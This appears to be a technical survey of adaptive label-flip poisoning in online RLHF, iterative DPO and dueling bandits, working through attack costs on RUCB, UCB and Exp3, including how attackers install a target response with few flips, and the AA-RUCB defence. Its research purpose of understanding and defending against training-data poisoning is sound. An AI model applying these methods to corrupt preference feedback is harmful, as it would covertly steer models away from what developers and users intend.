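# Adaptive label corruption in online and iterative preference learning

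## How models learn from live comparisons, and who might corrupt them

Preference learning trains a computer system from comparisons. A person picks the better of two outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs like the winner more likely. The method suits tasks where people can recognise quality more easily than they can define it. For example, most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer, but few could write down the rule they used. The best-known form of preference learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

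Developers can collect the comparisons in advance, as a fixed dataset, or during training, by asking about outputs the current model has just produced. In live collection, each recorded choice changes the model, which then produces the next pair. Anyone who can falsify some of the answers therefore influences both what the model learns and which outputs are compared next. An attacker who watches the process can also choose the moments when a false answer does the most harm. The main question about such attacks is how many fewer false answers they need than attacks that edit a finished dataset.

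### One round of training

A round of learning from fresh comparisons runs as follows.

1. The training system draws a prompt.
2. The current model generates two responses to it. Generation involves chance, so the two usually differ.
3. A labeller (a paid annotator, a user or another model) picks the better response, and the system stores the answer as a single bit.
4. An optimiser updates the model, either directly from the answer or through a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer.
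5. The updated model generates the responses for the next round.

Real systems run these steps in batches. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a version in which each round fits a reward model to human comparisons, trains the language model to score well on it, and then samples new pairs from the trained model. The paper gives Claude and the LLaMA series as examples of systems trained this way. The older offline pipeline fine-tunes on human demonstrations, fits a reward model, and then optimises against it, going through each stage once.

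A false answer given at the labelling step first harms the model during the update. In a live system, it also affects every later pair, because those pairs come from a model trained partly on that answer.

### The mathematical settings

Most of the theory rests on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt has a hidden reward $r(y)$ and that labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

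$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. Responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time, and even an honest labeller sometimes picks the worse of two responses. Many theorems allow other curves in place of $\sigma$ but require a minimum slope, usually written $\kappa$, because a label gives little information about the size of the difference where the curve is nearly flat.

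A *dueling bandit* is a minimal model of this problem. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner (the algorithm) picks two of $K$ options, called arms, and observes only which one won. Theorists often assume a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other more than half the time, and measure the learner by its regret, the total loss from choosing anything else. Definitions of this loss vary. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dueling Bandit*, add one for each arm in the pair that is not the Condorcet winner, while Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, add up the shortfalls in reward. Di and colleagues study a contextual version, which describes each arm by a list of features and lets the best choice change from round to round, much as the best answer changes with the prompt.

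*Online RLHF* extends the setting from single choices to sequences of choices. A policy, which maps each situation to an action, produces a trajectory, and a labeller compares it with another. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses one of the simplest protocols, in which the learner runs one trajectory per episode and receives one label showing whether it beat a fixed reference.

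*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a prompt $x$ with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against the reference. Iterative DPO repeats this in rounds. In each round, the current model generates pairs, a labeller judges them, and the optimiser minimises the loss on the new batch to produce the next model. *Iterative Finetuning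 is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) resets the reference in each cycle to that cycle's starting model.

In iterative DPO, the labeller is often a machine. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a common recipe in which developers fit a preference model to an existing dataset, then use it to pick the best and worst of several responses in every round. An attacker can corrupt either the machine labels or the older human dataset, where a single round of label flips could bias every later judgment.

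*Active querying* means choosing which pairs to label by how informative the answer should be. Ordinary online sampling relies on chance differences between a model's responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used estimates of their reward model's uncertainty to choose pairs. With this and other changes to the algorithm, Google DeepMind's Gemma models matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000.

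### The price of a reversed majority

A label flip reverses the recorded answer to a comparison, so that the loser goes into the record as the winner. The responses themselves stay as they were, which separates flipping from data injection, where an attacker adds new poisoned pairs. In symbols, let $l_t \in \{0,1\}$ be the true answer in round $t$ and let $c_t$ equal 1 if the attacker flips it. The learner receives

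$$o_t = l_t \oplus c_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le C,$$

where $\oplus$ turns a 0 into a 1 and back whenever $c_t = 1$. The sum is the attack cost, the number of labels the attacker falsifies over the whole run, and its upper limit $C$ is the corruption budget. (Some works write the budget as $A$ or $K$.) With numerical rewards, researchers have to distinguish how often an attacker interferes from how much, as *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) does. With comparisons the two measures coincide, since every flip has size one.

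Suppose response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, so honest labellers prefer A about 73 times in 100. An attacker who flips 24 of those 73 labels makes B appear to win 51 to 49. In general, the attacker must flip slightly more than a fraction $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12$ of all the labels, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. That is about 3 labels in 100 when the gap is 0.1 and about 46 when it is 3.

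The attacker in this example flips only A's wins. Flipping answers at random would also turn some of B's wins into A's. If A's true win rate is $p$ and the attacker flips a random share $q$ of the labels, A's recorded win rate is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, which stays above one half until $q$ reaches one half. Knowing the true answers therefore reduces the number of flips needed from more than 50 to 24, even if the attacker can't watch the learner. Someone who edits a finished dataset already has this advantage because they can read the answers.

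Watching the learner can help an attacker more by reducing the number of comparisons that need falsifying. In a dataset with 10,000 comparisons of A against B, reversing the majority takes about 2,300 flips, and that number grows in proportion to the data. A live learner might compare A with B a hundred times, treat A as the loser and rarely ask about it again, so 24 flips and a few later ones would cause the same mistake. The attack would be harder on a language model, because hardly any pair of responses recurs and a flip matters through its effect on how the model treats similar pairs.

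For DPO, that effect can be calculated exactly in a simplified case. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$ for fixed features $\psi$ and trainable weights $\theta$. Let $v$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and $z$ the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. With the honest label, the pair contributes a gradient of $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$. Swapping winner and loser changes the sign of both $v$ and $z$, which gives $\beta\sigma(z)v$. The flip therefore changes the gradient by $\beta v$, which doesn't depend on the current weights or the reference model.

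An attacker against such a learner can compute the push from each possible label flip without seeing how training is going. Knowing the current weights would still help the attacker decide which way to push the model and when to stop. Even so, choosing the best combination of flips is hard. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats it as a combinatorial problem that in general has no efficient exact solution. In a neural language model, the push from a given flip changes during training because the model's internal features change.

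### Who could falsify answers

The attackers with the least access are ordinary labellers. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) considers people who create fake accounts, or take over real ones, and vote for their own ends. They cannot choose which pairs the system shows those accounts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) model this limit by assuming that each incoming data point is poisoned with a small fixed probability, which represents a hostile minority in a large population of users.

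Other attackers have more direct access to the training system. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a malicious platform that runs training for its customers and corrupts their preference data. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who intercepts comparison results as they pass from labeller to learner, and they suggest the attacker could be a commercial competitor. Such an interceptor sees every comparison, and a platform operator could also read the model's weights. Much of the theory assumes the attacker sees every comparison, so its results apply more directly to insiders than to a crowd of fake accounts.

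### What "adaptive" means

Papers on live attacks use "adaptive" for several advantages that can occur separately. The learner may concentrate its queries on options that look good. The attacker may see each queried pair before deciding whether to flip the answer, and may also see the learner's current estimates, meaning its reward model, weights or table of scores.

Attackers save effort mostly because the learner concentrates its queries. A good bandit algorithm rarely tries options that look poor. If an attacker makes the best option look poor, the algorithm rarely tries it, and the attacker has to interfere only when it does. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, restate a theorem that if an algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds without interference is $R_T$, some attack with a budget of order $R_T$ forces regret proportional to $T$. The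 lower an algorithm's normal regret, the smaller the budget that is enough to mislead it. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, gave the first attack of this sort on two popular algorithms that learn from numerical rewards. The effort it requires grows only as the logarithm of $T$, which rises from 9.2 to 13.8 when a run lengthens from 10,000 rounds to a million.

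An attacker who sees the selected pair knows when to corrupt the feedback. Wang and colleagues illustrate this advantage with a simple strategy that makes the best option look bad each time the learner selects it. Against some algorithms, an attacker who acts after the selection can do this with total corruption that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, $T$. An attacker who must act before the selection has to corrupt the best option's reward in all $T$ rounds, because the learner might select it in any of them.

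Part of that difference comes from how corruption is counted. The advance attacker's total also includes corrupted rewards that the learner never looked at, whereas a labelling system has no answer to falsify for a pair that nobody asked about. An attacker who cannot watch a concentrating learner can also do better than the simple strategy. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) presents an attack that never observes the algorithm's behaviour. Against the algorithms analysed, it made the learner pick the attacker's chosen option in all but a vanishing share of rounds while corrupting only a vanishing share of rewards.

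An attacker who can see the learner's estimates has more power, but an attack can succeed with little corruption even without that access. Lyu and colleagues' attacker has a target arm and does nothing when the learner compares two other arms. When the target is in the pair, the attacker alters the recorded answer so that the target wins with a fixed probability above one half. The attacker uses only the pair and the answer, not the true preferences or the algorithm's internal scores, yet the total corruption needed against a standard dueling-bandit algorithm grows only logarithmically with $T$.

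Lyu and colleagues call this attacker "much more adaptive" than earlier ones, who had to act before the learner chose. The same attacker would be non-adaptive under the definition in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which reserves "adaptive" for attacks that depend on the learner's Q-table, its running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The paper proves that in some reinforcement-learning problems, knowing the Q-table greatly speeds up an attack. Definitions of "weak" also differ. Di and colleagues call an attacker "strong" who sees the chosen pair and the true answer, and "weak" if that information arrives too late. Wang and colleagues use "strong" the same way, but they call an attacker "medium" who acts before seeing the current choice, and "weak" one who does not react to the learner at all.

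| Attacker | Sees the queried pair before acting | Uses the learner's estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Sees a finished dataset, with no live queries | No | The dataset attacker in Yang and colleagues' work on DPO |
| Advance | No | May react to earlier rounds | The "medium" adversary of Wang and colleagues |
| Post-action | Yes, with the true answer | Not needed | Lyu and colleagues; Di and colleagues |
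| History-dependent | Yes | Yes | The "adaptive" attacker of Zhang and colleagues |

The distinction between post-action and history-dependent attackers is not always sharp. An attacker who knows the algorithm and has seen every pair and every recorded answer can recompute the estimates. This takes a few lines of arithmetic in a bandit problem, but for a large language model it would require repeating the training run, so the distinction still matters in practice there.

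### Raising regret and installing a target

An attacker may simply want the learner to perform badly, which means raising its regret. This is the looser aim, since any inferior choice adds to regret. The attacker may instead want to install a target, making the learner favor one chosen option or policy over all others. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) distinguishes the two aims and leaves open how to defend against an attacker who promotes a target.

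An attacker can need far fewer flips to cause regret proportional to $T$ than to install a chosen response, because the reward gaps to overcome can be smaller. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2.8 and 0. The first beats the second with probability $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$, so the attacker needs about 6 flips per 100 comparisons to make the second look better. The learner then loses 0.2 of reward each time it uses the second response, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. To install the third response, the attacker has to make it beat both of the others, which takes about 46 flips per 100 comparisons with the first and 45 per 100 with the second.

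Regret also grows gradually with the attack budget. Wang and colleagues prove that, with $K$ options and numerical rewards, some attack of budget $C$ inflicts regret of order $KC$ on any learner, so even a small budget can cause some damage. A target attack, by contrast, may achieve nothing if it fails to make its option the apparent winner.

An attacker cannot make a learner prefer some targets, however much data they corrupt. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) shows this for bandits whose options share a common set of weights. Corrupting one option's record also shifts the estimates for related options, so there may be no consistent set of weights under which the target looks best. Language models also share weights across all their responses, so results about independent options may not carry over to them.

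### Kinds of evidence

Theorems about bandits and ranking prove that a small number of flipped labels is enough to attack a specific algorithm successfully, mostly where options are few and comparisons repeat. Guarantees for robust learners cap the damage that any attacker with $C$ flips can do, provided the modelling assumptions hold, and many require the learner to know a limit on $C$ beforehand. Neither kind of result isolates how much an attacker gains from watching the learner. That requires comparing an attacker who reacts with one who cannot, on the same learner and with the same budget.

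Yang, Lyu and colleagues bring the theory closer to practice by extending it to online RLHF, though their learner still asks the same question many times. Experiments on language models are more realistic but offer no proofs, and most of them poison a dataset before training begins. Work on active querying is relevant to how much a single label can matter when the system asks for fewer of them. Observations of live feedback systems indicate how closely an outsider could match the attacker assumed in the theorems. In 2025, Yang, Lyu and colleagues judged that nobody had yet studied attacks on online RLHF systematically. Any estimate for a large language model trained over many rounds still has to be pieced together from these separate lines of work.

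## Attack theorems for dueling bandits

Attacks on dueling bandits extend attacks on ordinary bandits, where the learner picks one arm at a time and receives a numerical reward. Both need little total corruption because a good learner soon stops trying arms that look bad.

### Dragging down the rivals

Jun and colleagues place the attacker between the learner and the source of its rewards. In each round the attacker sees which arm the learner picked and the resulting reward, subtracts some amount from it, and passes on the rest. The attack cost is the total amount subtracted.

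Suppose the attacker knows every arm's true average reward, and let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which arm $i$'s average exceeds the target's. Whenever the learner picks an arm better than the target, the attacker subtracts slightly more than $\Delta_i$ from the reward, so the learner's data look like they came from a problem in which the target is the best arm. A learner whose regret grows as $\ln T$ without corruption will therefore try the other arms only about $\ln T$ times. The attacker changes rewards only on those occasions, so the total corruption is of order $\sum_i \Delta_i \ln T$.

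Raising the target's rewards would also make it look best, but the attacker would then have to corrupt the reward each time the learner chose the target. A successful attack makes the learner choose the target in nearly every round, so the total corruption would grow in proportion to $T$.

Jun and colleagues' attack doesn't require knowing the arms' true averages. It tracks each arm's recorded average and subtracts just enough from the rivals' rewards to hold each rival's average a small margin below the target's. The attack is history-dependent because the size of each change depends on the learner's current estimates. An attacker could instead subtract one fixed amount from every rival's rewards, but this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between a rival and the target, and it subtracts more than necessary from rivals that were barely ahead.

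The attack was tested on two algorithms. ε-greedy usually picks the arm with the best average and occasionally picks one at random. With two arms, it chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average, with a larger bonus for arms it has tried less, and picks the arm with the highest total. It chose the worse arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without.

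### How little an attacker can spend

UCB's bonus for an arm tried $N$ times is $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T/N}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) shows that an attacker can cancel this bonus with one large corruption for each rival of the target arm. If the attacker knows $T$ and pushes a rival's first recorded reward more than $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$ below the target's, UCB will very probably never pick that rival again. The total corruption is of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$. If $T$ is unknown, the attacker can widen the margin by 10% each time the learner returns to the rival, and the total corruption is of the same order.

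Zuo (2024), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, proves matching lower bounds on the total corruption needed to attack UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which chooses arms by random draws from its current probability estimates. A successful attack on UCB needs at least order $\sqrt{\ln T}$. The minimum for ε-greedy is of order $\ln T$, because its random picks keep returning to the competing arm and the attacker has to corrupt the feedback again.

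An attacker on comparisons cannot use Zuo's shortcut, because one flip changes the record by only one win. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* proves the closest result for ordinary bandits, with rewards between 0 and 1. It shows that UCB's regret stays sublinear in $T$ under any attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than $\ln T$. The proof uses the fact that, for large enough $t$, UCB has tried every arm at least $\ln(t/2)$ times by round $t$, whatever rewards it has seen. With ten arms and a million rounds, that is at least 13 tries per arm. The paper also shows that corruption of order $\ln T$ is enough to force linear regret, using an attacker who sets the reward of every arm except the target to zero and leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

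### Learners that expect changing rewards

The results above assume that each arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* drops this assumption and covers every "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose regret is of order $T^a$, with $1/2 \le a < 1$, even when the losses change arbitrarily from round to round. If the target's own loss always stays some distance below the maximum, an attacker can report the maximum loss for every other arm. The learner then chooses the target in all but order $T^a$ rounds, and the attacker changes the losses by a total of order $T^a$. The attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm or the losses in advance.

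The attacker fixes the attack rule before the first round. The learner's choices determine only how often the attacker has to apply it, so attacking an algorithm with lower regret takes less corruption.

The matching lower bound uses Exp3, which picks arms at random and lowers an arm's probability as its losses accumulate. If Exp3 starts with equal probabilities for $K$ arms and learns at rate $\eta$, it picks any given arm at least $T/K - \eta T L$ times on average, where $L$ is the expected total loss it observes from that arm. If a rival arm's true loss is always zero, all of $L$ comes from the attacker, who must add an expected total loss of at least about $1/(\eta K)$ to make the learner abandon the arm. When $\eta$ is of order $T^{-a}$, this is order $T^a$.

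In a simulation with two arms, the target arm's loss was always 0.5 and the other arm's was always 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target 98.5% of the time under attack and 1.5% of the time without it. The attacker changed the losses by a total of about 14,500. Over 1,000 rounds the total change was 185, but Exp3 chose the target only 81.5% of the time. The attack is harder when the target's true loss is always the maximum, because the attacker must then also change the loss in rounds where Exp3 chooses the target. Over a million rounds in that case, the total change was about 114,000, and Exp3 chose the target 92.4% of the time.

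### How RUCB chooses a pair

Lyu and colleagues carry the idea over to comparisons by attacking Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), which Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. RUCB keeps a table of wins. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times arm $i$ has beaten arm $j$, and $N_{ij}$ the number of times the learner has compared them. The optimistic estimate of $i$'s chance of beating $j$ at round $t$ is

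$$u_{ij}(t) = \frac{w_{ij}(t)}{N_{ij}(t)} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{N_{ij}(t)}}.$$

The first term is the recorded win rate. The second is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Each round has three steps.

1. RUCB forms a pool of possible champions, containing every arm whose optimistic estimate is at least one half against all the others. It picks a champion $c$ from the pool, or from all the arms if the pool is empty.
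2. It picks as opponent the arm $d$ with the highest optimistic estimate of beating $c$. For this step, the champion's score against itself is exactly one half.
3. It compares $c$ with $d$ and records the winner.

Once every rival's optimistic estimate against the champion falls below one half, the champion has the highest score in the second step, and RUCB compares the champion with itself. That comparison yields no information and, if the champion is the best arm, adds no regret. The bonus grows slowly with $\ln t$, so RUCB occasionally compares the champion with a rival again.

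Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on finding the best ranking method for a search engine, with preferences drawn from simulated clicks. Its regret was 5 to 10 times lower than a strong earlier algorithm's. They also proved that, after an initial stage, RUCB compares arms $i$ and $j$ at most about $4\alpha \ln t / \min(\Delta_i^2, \Delta_j^2)$ times, where $\Delta_i$ is now the margin above one half by which the Condorcet winner beats arm $i$. Lyu and colleagues' attack exploits this bound.

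### The attack on RUCB

Lyu and colleagues' attacker interferes only when the learner compares the target arm $k$ with a rival $i$. For each rival, the attacker chooses in advance a win rate $\tilde p_{ki}$ above one half for the target. Each time that comparison comes up, the attacker draws a random winner, picking the target with probability $\tilde p_{ki}$, and flips the true answer if it differs from the draw.

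Lyu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this attack uses $O(K \ln T)$ flips. They measure its success by attack regret, which adds one for each arm in the compared pair that is not the target. The attack regret is $O(K^2 \ln T)$, so RUCB compares the target with itself in all but $O(K^2 \ln T)$ of the $T$ rounds.

The proof begins by replacing the attack with an equivalent problem without corruption. The bias of the attacker's coin does not depend on the round or on anything the learner has done, so the learner's records have the same distribution as uncorrupted records from a problem in which the target beats each rival with probability $\tilde p_{ki}$ and all other preferences are unchanged. The target is the Condorcet winner of that problem, so every guarantee about how quickly RUCB finds a Condorcet winner applies to the target.

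Next, Lyu and colleagues count how often RUCB compares the target with a given rival. The rival's recorded win rate settles near $1 - \tilde p_{ki}$, which is below one half, while its bonus shrinks. After

$$N_i = \left\lceil \frac{\left(\sqrt{\alpha \ln T} + \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln (1/\delta_2)}\right)^2}{(\tilde p_{ki} - \tfrac12)^2} \right\rceil$$

comparisons, the rival's optimistic estimate against the target is below one half with probability at least $1-\delta_2$. The first square root covers the bonus, and the second allows for bad luck in the coin tosses. The rival then drops out of the pool of possible champions, because membership requires an estimate of at least one half against every arm. Nor can RUCB pick it as the target's opponent, because the target's score against itself is higher. Their comparisons stop, and so do the flips. Because the formula uses $\ln T$ and not the smaller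 $\ln t$, the bonus cannot grow enough to bring the rival back before the run ends.

The remaining comparisons, which the attacker does not corrupt, are between two arms that are not the target. RUCB's guarantee limits each of the $(K-1)(K-2)/2$ such pairs to order $\ln T$ comparisons, which produces the $K^2 \ln T$ term in the attack regret.

| Learner and feedback | Cost that is enough | Proven minimum cost | Source |
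|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, changes of any size | order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ | order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ | Zuo |
| ε-greedy, changes of any size | order $\ln T$ | order $\ln T$ | Jun and colleagues; Zuo |
| UCB, rewards between 0 and 1 | order $\ln T$ | order $\ln T$ | *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* |
| Learners with regret of order $T^a$, losses between 0 and 1 | order $T^a$ if the target's loss stays below the maximum | order $T^a$ for attackers who don't know the algorithm | *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* |
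| RUCB, comparisons | order $K \ln T$ | none proved | Lyu and colleagues |

### The cost in numbers

Suppose there are ten arms and a million rounds, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta_2 = 0.01$, and the target truly beats each rival 30% of the time but the attacker raises this to 75%. Then $\sqrt{\ln T} \approx 3.717$ and $\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln 100} \approx 1.517$. The square of their sum is about 27.4, and dividing by $0.25^2$ gives 438.4, so the bound is 439 comparisons per rival.

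Lyu and colleagues convert comparisons into flips by multiplying by $(\tilde p_{ki} - p_{ki})/(1 - p_{ki})$, where $p_{ki}$ is the true win rate. The factor here is $0.45/0.7 \approx 0.643$, which gives about 282 flips per rival and 2,540 for all nine, or about 0.25% of the million labels.

The multiplier is slightly off. It is the share of the target's losses that the attacker must reverse, and the target loses only 70% of its comparisons. An attacker who reverses only losses needs to flip 45% of the comparisons, or about 198 per rival and 1,778 in all. The rule that Lyu and colleagues state uses a coin toss that doesn't depend on the true answer, so it also turns some wins into losses and flips 60% of the comparisons, or about 2,370. The order of growth is unaffected, since each comparison can be flipped at most once and there are at most 3,951 comparisons across the nine rivals.

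Raising the target's win rate reduces the total number of flips the attack needs. A larger margin takes more flips per comparison, but it eliminates rivals soon enough to lower the total. The table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Forced win rate | Comparisons per rival | Total flips, by the paper's formula | Total flips, reversing losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10,960 | 35,229 | 24,660 |
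| 0.60 | 2,740 | 10,569 | 7,398 |
| 0.75 | 439 | 2,540 | 1,778 |
| 0.95 | 136 | 1,137 | 796 |

An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore needs more label flips. A target that wins 55% of its comparisons looks unremarkable but requires about 30 times as many flips as one that wins 95%.

The theorem also includes an initial stage, during which RUCB's estimates may still be unreliable. Its length is

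$$\tau = \left(\frac{(4\alpha - 1)K^2}{(2\alpha - 1)\,\delta_1}\right)^{1/(2\alpha-1)},$$

where $\delta_1$ is a second failure probability. With $\delta_1 = 0.01$, $\tau$ is $300/0.01 = 30,000$ rounds. The whole guarantee then holds with probability at least $1 - 0.01 - 9 \times 0.01 = 0.90$. After the initial stage, the bound allows up to 884 comparisons for each of the 36 pairs without the target, about 31,800 rounds. Adding the 3,951 comparisons with the target and the initial stage itself, RUCB spends at most about 66,000 of the million rounds on anything other than comparing the target with itself.

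Both the cost and the initial stage grow with the number of arms. With 1,000 arms and the same settings, the initial stage lasts 300 million rounds, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of a million rounds. This limits what the result implies for language models, which can produce far more than 1,000 different responses to a prompt.

The attack also needs few flips because RUCB compares the target with itself. In a dueling bandit, one label records the result for both arms, so the attacker cannot lower a rival without also raising the target. Raising the target in an ordinary bandit takes a lot of corruption because the learner keeps choosing it. RUCB keeps choosing the target too, but when it compares the target with itself, there is no answer to falsify. Lyu and colleagues' listing of RUCB includes a note to keep the two arms distinct, and the proof works only if that note applies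 just to ties. If RUCB had to pair the target with a rival in every round, an attacker holding the win rate at 75% would need about 450,000 flips in a million rounds. An attacker would face the same problem with a training system that always shows labellers two different responses, unless both responses already showed the behaviour the attacker wanted.

### Comparison with a fixed dataset

If the million comparisons were already in a dataset, spread evenly over the 45 pairs of ten arms, each pair would have about 22,200 comparisons. To give the target a majority over each of its nine rivals, a static attacker would have to raise the target's win rate from 30% to just above 50%. This takes about 4,440 flips per rival and 40,000 in all, about 16 times the 2,540 flips in the live case.

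The difference widens with more data. For 10 million comparisons, the static attacker needs 400,000 flips, while the bound for the live attack rises only to 2,835. But below about 54,000 comparisons, the static attacker needs fewer flips than Lyu and colleagues' bound for the live attack, although the live attack may succeed with fewer flips than its bound.

These figures depend on the dataset's comparisons being spread evenly. If an efficient learner had collected the dataset, it would contain few comparisons involving a poor target arm, and a static attacker could also reverse those with little corruption. The live attacker has an advantage because the learner makes few comparisons with the target *after* the corruption begins and never collects the uncorrupted comparisons that would correct the mistake.

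The attack rule does not use the learner's estimates, so a labeller who consistently favoured one option would produce the same records, even without knowing that a bandit algorithm was running. Lyu and colleagues do not test whether an attacker who could read the learner's internal state, such as RUCB's table of wins, could succeed with fewer flips.

The attacker needs access to nearly every comparison that involves the target. The attacker flips few labels in total, but flips about half of the labels on those comparisons. Suppose instead that the attacker controls a random share $q$ of all labels and always declares the target the winner. The target's recorded win rate becomes $0.3 + 0.7q$, which exceeds one half only when $q$ is above about 29%. Fake accounts that supplied 5% of the labels could not carry out this attack, even though 5% of a million labels is 20 times the number of flips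 it needs.

### Simulations of the attack

Lyu and colleagues simulated ten arms over 500,000 rounds, with the weakest arm as the target. Its true win rate against the best arm was 0.05, and the attacker raised the observed rate to 0.95. The number of flips grew in line with $K \ln T$. RUCB quickly found the best arm without an attack, but under attack its regret grew by about 2 per round, the highest rate possible, because it almost always chose two wrong arms.

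Varying one setting at a time gave results that matched the theorem's predictions. Forcing a higher win rate reduced both the cost and the attack regret, while adding arms or raising $\alpha$ increased them. Each setting had only three runs.

The simulations used $\alpha = 0.6$. At that value, with ten arms and $\delta_1 = 0.01$, the initial stage lasts about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ rounds, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the simulations. The attack still worked within 500,000 rounds, so the theorem's initial stage is probably much longer than the attack needs. However, the simulations cover only artificial preferences that vary smoothly with an arm's rank.

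### A defence that assumes a corruption budget

Lyu and colleagues also propose Attack-Aware RUCB (AA-RUCB), which changes one line of the algorithm. The learner must know an upper limit $A$ on the number of flips, and it adds a third term to every optimistic estimate:

$$u_{ij}(t) = \frac{w_{ij}(t)}{N_{ij}(t)} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{N_{ij}(t)}} + \frac{\alpha A \sqrt{\ln t}}{K^2 N_{ij}(t)}.$$

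The extra term keeps arms with a poor record in contention for longer. An attacker with $A$ flips can shift a pair's recorded win rate by at most $A/N_{ij}$. If the extra term is at least that large, the true win rate stays within the learner's confidence interval, so false labels won't make the learner discard the real winner. Lyu and colleagues prove regret of $O(K^2 \ln T + A\sqrt{\ln T})$, so the extra regret grows at most roughly in proportion to the attacker's budget.

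With the 2,540 flips from the worked example, $A\sqrt{\ln T}$ is about 9,400. Ignoring constants, a budget that controls ordinary RUCB for most of a million rounds would make AA-RUCB lose about 1% of them.

The guarantee takes effect only after a number of rounds that the $O$ notation hides. The added term equals $A/N_{ij}$ multiplied by $\alpha\sqrt{\ln t}/K^2$, so it covers the worst case only once $\alpha\sqrt{\ln t}$ reaches $K^2$, which happens at round $e^{K^4/\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 1$, that is about 8.9 million rounds for two arms, about $10^{35}$ for three, and $e^{10,000}$ for ten, which no run could reach.

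Dividing the added term by $K^2$ keeps the regret low because it cancels the growth in extra comparisons, which accumulate over roughly $K^2/2$ pairs. Adding the full $A/N_{ij}$ would protect the learner from the start, but the same analysis would then give a regret term of order $K^2 A$.

Lyu and colleagues call $K^2 \ln T$ the optimal rate without attacks. But *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) reports a lower bound of order $K \ln T$ and an upper bound of the same order for RUCB. AA-RUCB's bound is therefore a factor of $K$ above the best known rate even when $A$ is zero.

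AA-RUCB did better in simulation than its theorem guarantees. Over 500,000 rounds with a budget of about 7,070 flips, its regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. Its final regret also stayed well below the worst case for budgets from about 3,500 to 35,000. If these runs had ten arms, as the attack simulations did, the added term covered only about 154 flips per pair at the end of the run, roughly 2% of the budget. Lyu and colleagues do not state whether the simulated attacker followed their own attack rule. An attacker who concentrated the whole budget on comparisons involving the real winner would be a harder test. Di and colleagues test a different robust learner against a related attacker, which makes one inferior arm win every comparison until the budget runs out.

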